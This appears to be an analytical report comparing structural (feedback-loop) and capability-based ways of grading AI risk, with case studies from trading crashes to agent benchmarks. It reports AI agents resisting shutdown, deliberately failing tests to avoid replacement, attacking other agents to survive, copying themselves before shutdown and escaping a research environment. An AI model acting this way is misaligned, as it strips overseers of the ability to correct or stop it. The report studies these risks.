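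Overall, agents gave their own fate as the reason in 37% of self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. A stated reason may not be the real cause, so Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who would bear the consequences. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score changed nothing. This suggests that some of the behaviour is self-protective.

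Much of agents' resistance to removal protects something other than the agent. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents broke a cost-cutting rule in 64% of episodes when it would remove an ordinary tool and in 51% when it would remove the agent itself, a difference that could be due to chance. An operator could protect the clinic's notes by making a backup, but that would not stop an agent that was protecting itself.

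When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, self-preservation was slightly more common than when the agent had to carry out the step itself (35% of episodes against 30%), but it blocked the step less often.

The researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the agents, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary use. One older model, GPT-4.1-mini, played every human and simulated every tool, and the human stayed silent after handing over the decision. The 12 scenarios used to test pressures have similar plots, and most models ran each one only twice. Some apparent resistance was probably incompetence, as when an agent ended the conversation too early.

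The agents may also have detected that they were in a test. Zhang and colleagues had saved reasoning from three models, and for two of these the reasoning described nearly every episode as a probable test. Those two models still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of the episodes with saved reasoning, so suspicion of a test doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

### Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5

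Comparing two models of the same generation from the same developer is a fairly clean way to test whether capability predicts self-preservation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller and less capable of the two, showed self-preservation in 61% of episodes, the second-highest rate of the 15 models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the third-lowest rate.

The two models also resisted in different ways. Haiku mostly stalled and cited its own fate more often than any other reason. Opus mostly objected openly on behalf of other people, and the necessary step still happened in most cases. The judges found no covert action by Opus and no interference with the mechanism that would remove it.

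Part of the gap may come from the scoring. In 43% of its cases, Haiku handed the decision back to the human, which counts as a delay because the human had delegated it. Many employers would be happy with that. But even if none of those cases counted, Haiku's rate would still be about 35%.

The more capable model resisted less in this pair, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher rate than its smaller relative, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the old and fairly weak gpt-4o-mini had the fifth-lowest rate. The three lowest rates belong to strong recent models, so the newest large models may tend to resist less, but capability scores would still have been a poor way to predict any particular model's rate.

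Differences in training are a more likely explanation, though the benchmark results don't show which part of the training matters. The effect of the changes also varied by model. Replacing deletion with restriction cut Haiku's rate of blocking the necessary step by 39 percentage points, while none of the eight changes made much difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Simulated survival and real copies

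An earlier experiment placed agents in a much simpler world where they could die. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which creatures gather food on a grid. An agent used 2 units of energy for each move and 1 for staying still, and gained 50 from a food source. It died if it ran out. Agents could also share energy, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or reproduce using 150 units. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

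In the harshest test, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side in a world without food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. These percentages are all approximately multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials, or a small multiple of six.

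When the prompt added that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the model was following whatever role the prompt implied. The added sentence had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still attacked half the time.

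In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only 33% of the time when it had to cross poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, even with the poison. Turning back doesn't necessarily show self-preservation, because an agent that expects to die on the way may reasonably conclude that it can't fetch the treasure.

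Agents with plenty of food also reproduced without any instruction to do so, and the population grew exponentially. Reproduction was only an action within the simulation, and no agent copied itself to another computer. The researchers had to pay for every new agent's use of the model, so they ran this part with GPT-4o-mini alone. Within the simulated world, the agents maintained themselves by gathering the energy they needed, but if the system's boundary also includes the computers and the bill, the researchers maintained them.

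Zhang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Meinke and others as evidence on real replication. In these experiments, agents copied themselves to another server before a scheduled shutdown. Copying the weights is only one stage of replication. RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, covers the stages separately, from obtaining resources to keeping a copy running. The best models of the time could do many of the parts but struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones can probably do more. In 2026, sign-up checks were still a serious obstacle for OpenLife's agents, and people had to open accounts for them.

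### Three separate questions

Persistent agents differ in whether they act on feedback, whether they try to keep running, and whether they can keep themselves running. Someone who asks only whether an agent has reached level four is likely to mix up these three properties.

| System | Acts on feedback | Tries to continue | Keeps itself going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models tested by Gumaan | Often in the wrong direction | Not tested | No |
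| Claude Opus 5.5 in SURVAIVAL | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 in SURVAIVAL | Yes | In 61% of episodes | No |
| Sugarscape agents | Yes | Depends on the model and the wording | Only within the simulation |
| OpenLife agents | Yes | Yes, after prompts that encouraged it | Slightly, by saving money |

Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted often in SURVAIVAL, but an operator who controls its computers can end the matter by turning them off.

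## Whether structure predicts danger better than capability

An operator can turn off an agent only if somebody notices in time that it has gone wrong. The case for grading AI systems by structure, meaning their level on Boulding's scale, starts from this requirement and has three premises.

1. Runaway behaviour, drift and resistance to correction arise from feedback loops.
2. When a loop runs without people in it, they lose a chance to correct it.
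3. Tests of a model can miss the loops that somebody later puts it in.

Proponents of this classification argue that, if all this is true, a model's risk grade should depend on its structure and not on what it can do in a test.

### Worley's proposal

The clearest statement of this view is *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, which Gordon Seidoh Worley published in March 2024. Worley imagines two machines that make paperclips. The open-loop machine can't respond when it makes fewer paperclips than it could, so it has to be improved by a person, who can first consider whether more paperclips would be good. The closed-loop machine can measure its own output and improve without human help. Worley also argues that a device that launches nuclear missiles automatically is potentially much more dangerous than a system in which a person makes the final decision.

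Worley would therefore put a moratorium on autonomous systems that have no human in the loop, and especially on AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses that this would make the world perhaps 20% safer.

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* concedes five problems. No real system is completely open-loop. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, as the two booksellers' programs did. A language model with fixed weights can look open-loop even though its memory changes its behaviour. A closed-loop system might be mistaken for an open-loop one until nobody can control it. Finally, people will keep improving open-loop AI, and those improvements can make it dangerous too.

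Most of these problems would make the moratorium hard to enforce, but the last one weakens the case for it, because the person who improves the paperclip machine may just want more paperclips.

One commenter called the proposal a non-starter because it gets its safety by crippling what AI can do. Worley replied that most AI safety policies work like that. Reynolds objected that closed-loop AI already runs factories, self-driving cars and even some ovens, so any rule should start from the ways control engineers have made those systems safe. When another commenter asked about language models without memory, Worley answered that some systems are more closed than others, and suggested minimizing the feedback that AI can respond to. That would turn a yes-or-no rule into a matter of degree, but less feedback is not always safer.

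The comments also contain a good example supporting the first premise. Suppose a chatbot sends out agents to research whether its answers were right, retrains on what they find, and leaves out any training text that contradicts their findings. If the agents accept a false claim even once, the chatbot will filter out the evidence against it and may never correct the error. This loop could produce both drift and resistance to correction.

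### The flash crash of 2010

Two US stock market accidents are useful tests of the premises because the programs involved were simple and regulators investigated both in detail.

On 6 May 2010, prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 40 minutes. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's selling program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

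The rule tied the program's selling speed to trading volume, but that volume included the program's own sales and the resales when other traders passed the contracts on. At the worst moment, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and kept only about 200.

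A simple model shows how this could get out of hand. Let V be the volume in one minute and B the part that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m trades, counting the first sale and every resale. Then

V(next) = B + 0.09·m·V.

The equation is the same as for the football clips, with 0.09m in place of ε, where m is the number of times each contract changes hands. The volume settles at 1.8 times B if m is 5, and at ten times B if m is 10. If m is above about 11, the volume and the program's sales grow until the program has nothing left to sell. The real market was far more complicated, and the reported figures don't give a value for m.

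By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk to less than 1% of what they had been that morning. The trouble spread to individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices.

The selling program could do only one thing, and no test of its abilities would have shown that it was dangerous. This supports the first premise, although a missing feedback loop also contributed, since a program that took account of the price could have sold more slowly as the price fell.

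The third premise also gets some support. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the high-frequency traders' behaviour in the crash with the three days before it, and found that they responded to price changes in the same way throughout. Anyone who had tested the traders' programs on one of those ordinary days would have seen the same behaviour and had no reason to worry about it.

The second premise is weaker. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped all E-mini trading for five seconds. It was designed to act when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started.

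CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one event can't show what would have happened without it, but the timing fits. The safeguard was a closed loop with no person in it, and a person would hardly have understood the problem within five seconds.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, bought and sold shares that nobody had asked for. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

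The router split each large order into smaller ones. An old part of its code, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so on 1 August the eighth server began running Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

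In 45 minutes Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Another part of the system had recorded that the customer orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

The loss therefore came from a missing feedback loop. Power Peg had been a feedback controller, at level three, because it compared the shares traded with the shares ordered. Without the count of shares traded, it was a mechanism, at level two, so it moved down Boulding's scale just as it became dangerous. A defender of the first premise could reply that "runaway" should mean growth that feeds on itself, and that Knight's orders did not grow that way. That definition is fair, but Knight still lost $460 million, and a risk classification should be able to identify the danger of such a loss in advance.

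People had several chances to correct the router. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as trading began. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

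An automatic limit would have worked much better. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. If they grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the router in the first second. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

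### How far the premises hold

Feedback loops cause runaway behaviour and drift, as the recommender services and the flash crash show, but a missing loop can cause them too. An assessor needs to know what kind of feedback a loop contains and how late it arrives, and a system's level in Boulding's hierarchy doesn't indicate either. The level also doesn't explain resistance to correction. In SURVAIVAL, all 15 models worked with similar simulated tools, which puts them all at level three, yet their rates of self-preservation varied widely.

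The second premise is true almost by definition, since a loop without people gives them no chance to step in. That chance is worth more when the loop is slow and when it is hard to specify in advance what should stop it. Knight's loss grew far too fast for people to discuss what to do, and a dollar limit is easy to specify. It is much harder to specify when AI research has started to produce models with bad aims, and a company that takes weeks to train each model has time to check. Worley's proposal is therefore most convincing for its main intended use, AI that trains other AI, at least while each round is slow.

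People who classify systems by their design can miss loops, just as tests can. A reader of Power Peg's original design would have found a function that counts completed trades and classified the program as level three. Only a test could have shown that the function no longer worked, and the SEC thought that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the fault. When Knight reviewed its controls before the accident, it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

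The third premise is also a weaker objection to capability tests than it seems. OpenAI already tests models inside a scaffold and reassesses them when deployment conditions change significantly. The premise supports grading a whole system as people use it, which a company could do with either scale.

### Where capability matters more

Even if all three premises always held, they would only concern harm that arises from a system's own loops. A model that acts on no feedback can still help an attacker kill thousands of people by answering a single question about a virus.

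Grading the model and the attacker together as one system would not explain why the model is more dangerous than an old chemistry textbook. An attacker who tries something, fails and consults the source again forms the same kind of closed loop with either one. The model is more dangerous because its answers are better, which is a difference in capability.

The structural grade also treats some improvements in safety as increases in risk. Suppose a car's brakes respond only to the pedal, and the manufacturer adds a system that measures the gap to the car in front and brakes when it closes too fast. The car now has a feedback loop with no person in it, which raises its grade. The system may sometimes brake for a shadow, but its purpose is to prevent crashes.

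Capability also limits what a loop can achieve. Suppose an agent tries to break into a computer, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 100 attempts, an agent that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 10% chance of getting in, and one that succeeds once in a hundred has a 63% chance. An agent that can't succeed gains nothing from more attempts. The loop matters a great deal, since a tester who gave the best agent only one attempt would probably see it fail. But all three agents have the same loop, so it can't explain the difference between them.

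The flash crash doesn't fit this pattern. The selling program had almost no capability, and it did its damage because somebody had given it $4.1 billion of contracts to sell. Neither a system's level nor its capability shows what it has permission to do.

### Self-maintenance as the danger line

The argument so far has concerned the third level, but Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues for drawing the line near the fourth. Bacteria, slime moulds and insects acted effectively on their own behalf long before intelligent animals evolved. Hossaini thinks that digital systems which seek energy and reproduce are a nearer and more plausible threat than superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The paper proposes safeguards including a ban on AI that harvests energy directly from its surroundings, worldwide energy audits to detect such systems, and containment methods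 borrowed from epidemic control.

The Morris worm, which had almost no intelligence, supports the claim that structure predicts danger better than capability. The energy audits seem less promising. An agent that rented a server would draw its electricity through the data centre's meter like any other customer, so the auditors would see nothing unusual. Solar-powered equipment with a little AI might also break the ban on harvesting energy without being a threat to anyone.

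Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a more sweeping argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence. It concerns fully self-sufficient machinery, which does its own mining, makes its own chips and repairs its own factories with no help from people. An agent that pays its own rent is far less self-sufficient than this. *Substrate Needs Convergence* summarises their conclusion that such machinery would evolve towards expanding itself until the earth was uninhabitable for biological life. They hold that no such machinery could be compatible with life, even in principle, and that the only safe course is not to build it.

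The argument starts from the fact that every physical part eventually wears out. The machinery would therefore have to keep making new parts, and both the parts and their software would change over time. This is hard to dispute given the definition.

The next step is selection, in which variants that happen to have effects that help them persist and multiply become more common, even if no part of the machinery plans it. Critics reply that selection needs competing variants, and that a single coordinated system could copy its software exactly and destroy any copy that differed, much as a body's defences destroy many early cancers. Ellen answers that these checks would leave behind the variants they couldn't detect.

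Suppose a variant makes up one part in a million of the total and leaves 1% more copies per generation than the standard version. It takes about 1,390 generations to make up half. A check that destroyed only 1% of the variant's copies in each generation would prevent this, since 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than one. Even a poor check can therefore be enough, as long as it can recognise the variant at all. The dispute is about whether variants that no check can recognise could have effects that grow large enough to kill people while remaining undetected or beyond repair. That seems possible, but Landry and Ellen's argument requires it to be unavoidable.

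Then they argue that machines and people need different conditions. Electronic hardware can work across a wider range of temperatures and pressures than a human body, and manufacturing it requires some extreme temperatures and pressures. Again this is true, but the heat can be confined to where it is needed. A steelworks keeps molten metal in its furnaces while people eat lunch in the next building. Ellen replies that selection has no plan and nobody would be deciding to keep the heat indoors. However, a furnace that leaks heat also wastes energy, so selection might well favour good insulation.

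The last step is that control is limited, because a machine can measure and model only a small part of its effects on the world, its corrections arrive late, and small errors can grow. One critic objected that an AI with good aims would foresee the danger and steer away from it. Ellen replied that it could only steer through control loops with these same limits. Both points seem correct but incomplete. But every controller has such limits. A thermostat measures the temperature at one point and ignores nearly everything else in the room, yet it keeps the room habitable. To prove their conclusion, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the remaining errors are always lethal eventually, for every possible design, which an informal argument can hardly do.

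This argument might justify great caution about building self-sufficient machinery, but it gives little support to grading by structure alone. Running mines, power stations and chip factories without people would take enormous capability, so capability tests would probably have revealed the danger long before a system could do this. The argument also doesn't help assessors tell today's systems apart, since none is close to self-sufficient.

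### Jaeger's objection

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, agrees that self-production is the crucial property, and concludes that because AI lacks it, calling AI systems agents is a mistake. Jaeger, a philosopher of biology, finds three differences between organisms and algorithms. An organism manufactures itself, which gives it its own goal of staying alive. Its "software" and "hardware" are inseparable, because a cell's genes specify the enzymes that read the genes. And it lives in a "large world", where it must work out which problems matter before solving them. An algorithm gets its goals from people, runs on hardware it didn't make, and deals only with problems that people have already defined.

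Jaeger adds that an algorithm doesn't need to be fed to keep existing, and that anyone can store, delete and reload it without affecting its performance. This description fits a weights file well. It fits an agent less well if the only copy of its memory has been erased, because reloading the agent would not restore that memory.

Jaeger accepts that a program could simulate self-production, but doubts that the simulation would have all the abilities of a living thing. True agency would probably need a machine that built its own hardware to suit its own goals, and Jaeger expects such agency, if it ever arises, to come from a biology laboratory. Until then, the danger lies in what people do with narrow AI, particularly programs that pass for humans. Jaeger wants regulation to ensure that people can tell algorithms from real agents.

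This account of the word "agency" could be right and still be a poor guide to risk. Jaeger says machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves, but agents in SURVAIVAL often resisted removal, and an operator has to deal with that whether the drive is intrinsic or comes from training. Jaeger also thought it extremely unlikely that an unaligned general AI would run free outside its computing environment. The model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 was not alive and may not count as general AI, but it did get out of a research environment.

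Language models now routinely handle vague requests, and agents work in large software projects that nobody has fully described to them, so the claim that algorithms can't handle ambiguous or ill-defined problems no longer holds. Finding their own purposes is still harder for them, as OpenLife showed. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, is more useful for risk assessment because it distinguishes several kinds and levels of agency and considers how AI systems with agency create risks of their own.

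If Jaeger is right about self-production, however, no AI system would reach a strict version of the fourth level of Boulding's scale for a long time. Nearly everything that regulators worry about would have to fit into the second and third levels.

### Eight systems on both scales

The table compares the two scales on eight kinds of system. The capability column gives each system's estimated tier under a company framework, and "none" means the system would probably not reach any tier.

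| System | Boulding's level | Likely capability tier | Harm it has done or could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with its heater | 3 | None | A cold or overheated house |
| Expert model that only answers questions | 2 | High or Critical in biology | Help with a weapon that kills thousands |
| Recommender service with its users | 3 | None | Small changes in the opinions of millions |
| Game-playing program | 3 | None, despite superhuman play | Somebody loses a game |
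| Trading algorithms | 3 for the fund's program, 2 for Knight's faulty router | None | Hundreds of millions of dollars lost in under an hour |
| Smart contract that sells pictures | 2 | None | Wasted fees and unwanted copies |
| OpenLife agent | 3, with a little of 4 | That of its language model | Unwanted mass posting, and perhaps worse if it had more money |
| Frontier coding agent | 3 | High or Critical in cybersecurity | Break-ins and sabotage |

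A thermostat and a coding agent share a level on Boulding's scale because both compare results with a target and adjust what they do. The scale leaves out how many things each can affect and how well each chooses its actions, so it misses nearly all of the difference in danger between them. Capability tiers capture much more of that difference.

Capability levels also predict danger better for the expert model and the game-playing program. Boulding's scale ranks the expert model low only because it doesn't act on its own results, and ranks the game-playing program higher because each move brings a reply.

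For the recommender service, the structural level is more informative than capability. Someone using a capability framework to look for sudden, severe harm will miss a service that changes many people slightly over several years, but someone looking for feedback loops will find one at once. However, a small bookshop's recommender with fifty customers has the same structural level as one with hundreds of millions.

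The capability tiers don't cover trading algorithms, because these algorithms have no general skill that could help an attacker. Boulding's scale at least draws attention to the fund's program and the market it was selling into. But the scale fails for Knight's router, which it would have graded lower after the fault than before, even though the fault made the router more dangerous.

Both scales put the smart contract near the bottom. Level two seems right because the contract doesn't steer its balance towards a target. Neither grade shows that it replicates. Replication wouldn't matter much in a contract that sells pictures, but it did in the Morris worm.

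An OpenLife agent has the same capability tier as a chatbot that runs on the same model. If the agent began to earn enough to cover its own running costs, it would move towards level four with no change in the model, and its operator could no longer stop it just by not paying for it. OpenLife's agents have done little damage, so there isn't yet evidence that a higher level brings greater harm.

### The five tests

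Boulding's scale clearly fails to sort systems by how much harm they could do. Level three contains a thermostat, a program that can only play games and an agent that can break into well-protected systems. The expert model, which might do the most harm, is a level below them. Capability tiers place the expert model and the coding agent sensibly but miss the danger of the trading algorithms. These eight cases were easy to find because they are so different, so the number each scale gets right would be weak evidence about AI systems in general.

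Neither scale fully describes the harm a system might do. A capability tier in biology or cybersecurity identifies the kind of danger. A structural level gives some idea of how harm might develop, for instance by repeating and growing, but not what kind of harm it would be. A level-three system might spread bad posts widely or run up a very large heating bill.

Assessors would probably find it about equally hard to agree on grades on either scale. Those using Boulding's scale must first decide on the system's boundary and the period to consider, but companies have had similar trouble with their own capability thresholds. Some of Boulding's distinctions are also quick to check. For example, it is often easier to establish whether a program receives the results of its actions than whether it gives a novice real help with a weapon. A regulator could settle the question by giving several assessors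 descriptions of the same twenty systems and comparing their grades on each scale.

Structure predicts danger best when a system changes after its developer has tested it. Rewording a prompt seldom changes the system's level, but connecting a chatbot to tools that return results moves it from level two to three, which is roughly when its operator should start to worry about what it does. The model's capability tier stays the same unless somebody tests it again. The level is less helpful once a system reaches three, because adding a memory or a bank account often doesn't change it.

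Both scales help identify safeguards, but for different parts of the problem. A company whose model is in a high capability tier should guard the weights and keep the model from helping attackers. A system that runs in a closed loop needs a limit on how far and how fast it can act, and an automatic stop for when it exceeds that limit. Knight needed the automatic stop regardless of its router's capability level, and testing the router's intelligence would not have led anyone to install one.

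## Using structure and capability together

An assessor could record a system's structure and its capability separately and use both. Researchers have proposed schemes that grade several properties of an AI system, but these mostly leave out self-maintenance.

### Schemes that grade several properties

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents from 0 to 5 on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy combines an agent's power over its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so an agent with limited power scores 1 in a simulated world and 3 in the physical one. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal to generating new goals, and generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

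| Agent | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The efficacy column separates the Go program from the car, which Boulding's scale can't do because both are at level three.

None of the four properties measures feedback directly. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring an agent's impact by its "empowerment", which is roughly how much its actions can influence what it later senses. Empowerment is a good measure of a feedback loop, but it is a poor measure of impact because it leaves out effects the agent can't sense. A machine that fired missiles and had no sensors would score zero.

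Self-maintenance is also missing. Another footnote calls the highest grade of goal complexity "autopoietic", but there the word means that an agent generates and modifies its own goals, which it could do even if its owner paid for everything it runs on.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades only autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Its five levels, L1 to L5, are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, the paper describes an agent with the same model and tools explaining the economic impact of generative AI at each level. At L1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At L4, the agent does the research and interrupts the user only for things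 like passwords. At L5, it delivers a finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these grades for agents that companies build for themselves. Other scales use the same numbers differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists one where the third grade means that a person and an AI work as equals, whereas at L3 in ARC the agent leads and consults the user.

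The five grades describe the feedback loop between an agent and its user, but not the one between the agent and everything else. If they applied to heating, a timer and a thermostat would both be at L5 because neither needs a person once it is running, even though only the thermostat responds to the temperature.

Feng and colleagues also propose measuring autonomy with a method they call assisted evaluation. The agent first works alone, and testers then give it increasing help until it reaches a required success rate. Its grade depends on the least help it needed. An incompetent agent that never asked for help would fail alone and receive a low grade, even though its owner could leave it running all night. The test therefore partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

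An earlier survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, covers feedback best. It lists characteristics without combining them into a grade. One is persistence. A system that runs for long periods without a reset has more time to drift from its design. Another is adaptation through feedback, including feedback that nobody intended. For example, if a behaviour happens to give a system more computing power and so improves its results, the system may learn to acquire resources. Even a diagnostic assistant designed to get no feedback may receive some, because its advice could affect which questions doctors bring to it later.

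The survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues covers about half of self-maintenance. They want safety assessors to consider everything a system depends on, such as energy, data, hardware and human labour, but the survey has no separate heading for whether the system obtains any of these for itself.

### How consistently people classify AI systems

Adding more properties helps only if assessors can agree on them. *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested whether people agree when classifying AI systems. It recruited 361 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person used one of four classification frameworks to label three to five systems from short descriptions, which produced 1,831 classifications in total. The systems included a missile defence system, a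 credit scorer and AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. Aiken called a label consistent if at least 65% of people chose it.

People agreed more about a system's impact than about its autonomy. One framework had three labels for autonomy ("action", "decision" and "perception") and three for impact. Using it, people labelled impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. Using a longer framework with nine properties, people labelled autonomy consistently for only one of seven systems, and experts had chosen a different label for that one.

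The longer framework also included a question about whether a model had acquired its abilities from human knowledge, from data, or from data and its own experience. This was probably the closest the study came to a question about feedback. People answered it consistently only for AlphaGo Zero.

Most participants were not experts, but a separate group of 11 US government staff had the same difficulty. The staff were consistent on 57% of impact classifications and 29% of autonomy classifications, though 11 people are too few to establish much.

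Even the 65% standard is fairly weak. Suppose there are three labels, 65% of people choose one of them, and the rest divide evenly between the other two. Two people picked at random then agree with probability

0.65² + 0.175² + 0.175² ≈ 0.48,

so they disagree slightly more often than they agree.

Aiken did not test "closed loop" or "self-maintaining" as labels. Assessors would probably disagree about "closed loop" if they had only descriptions as short as these. The description of the missile defence system, for example, covers detecting a missile and firing at it. An assessor would also need to know whether the radar then checks for a hit and the system fires again if it missed. Assessors would be much more likely to agree if they could try Ashby's test for loops on the running system.

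"Self-maintaining" has a different problem: almost no system today qualifies. Suppose two assessors each examine 100 systems and mark two as self-maintaining, with no overlap. They agree on 96 systems, but all 96 are ones that neither marked as self-maintaining. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, is slightly below zero. A study of this label would have to include many borderline cases, such as agents that pay part of their own costs.

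The CSET results suggest how to make structural labels easier to use. People classified systems more consistently when they had a summary of the labels to refer to. They also agreed more about autonomy when its labels were "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low". An assessor's form could therefore ask who pays for the server and what would happen if everyone ignored the system for a month, instead of using the word "self-maintaining".

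### Examining one loop at a time

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method safety engineers use to find ways that particular control loops could fail, without grading the whole system. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for industries where accidents kill people. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to systems that contain AI.

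The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws the control structure, showing who or what controls each process, by what actions, and with what feedback. The analyst then identifies control actions that could be unsafe and works out what could cause each one.

An action can be unsafe in four ways. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop can pause its sales agent. She might fail to pause it when it starts refunding every customer, or pause it needlessly and leave an order half finished. She might also pause it an hour too late, or let it restart before anybody has fixed the fault.

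Barrett and colleagues then look for possible causes in each part of the loop. The person in charge may be much slower than the AI, or may depend on it too heavily to stop it. A safety rule may disappear after a quiet period because nobody has seen it prevent anything. The person may also misjudge the AI, for instance because it recognised a test and behaved well only then. The AI may obey only the instructions that suit its goals, or it may refuse an instruction because it understands the purpose of the system better than the person does. The channel between them can also fail. In one scenario, an AI interferes with the login system so that a genuine command appears to come from an impostor.

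The shop's agent is at level three in all these cases, but the cases need different remedies. A faster alarm would help an owner who notices problems too late, but not one who can't afford to close the shop. STPA can also find accidents in which every part works as designed, as with the thermostat whose readings arrived a step late.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the method's limits. They analysed only one simple arrangement, in which people control a system containing AI while it operates, and left out groups of AI agents and AI that improves itself. They demonstrated STPA on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent looks for bomb threats in chats, and did not compare STPA with other methods. No such analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

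STPA also takes work, so a regulator overseeing a thousand systems couldn't start by analysing every loop in all of them. The regulator could use a capability tier or a structural level to help decide which systems to analyse first.

### Rules that already depend on structure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses structural terms in its definition of an AI system. The system must operate with some degree of autonomy, and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning it can learn while in use. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a model with fixed weights still counts. The definition also requires the system to infer how to produce its outputs. An ordinary thermostat falls outside the Act, despite its feedback loop, because people wrote its rule.

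The Act uses these terms to define AI, but its risk categories depend mainly on what people use a system for. Adaptiveness matters again for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. Article 15 requires their developers to reduce the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

A fault called "bursting" is a good engineering reason to treat adaptive systems separately. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes it in controllers that adjust their own settings. During a long calm period, such a controller gets too little information to keep its settings accurate, and they drift. The controller suddenly begins to oscillate, uses the information from the oscillation to correct its settings, and settles down again. Simple controllers such as thermostats had not shown this fault, and designers could not predict it because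 it appeared only when the controller was running real equipment.

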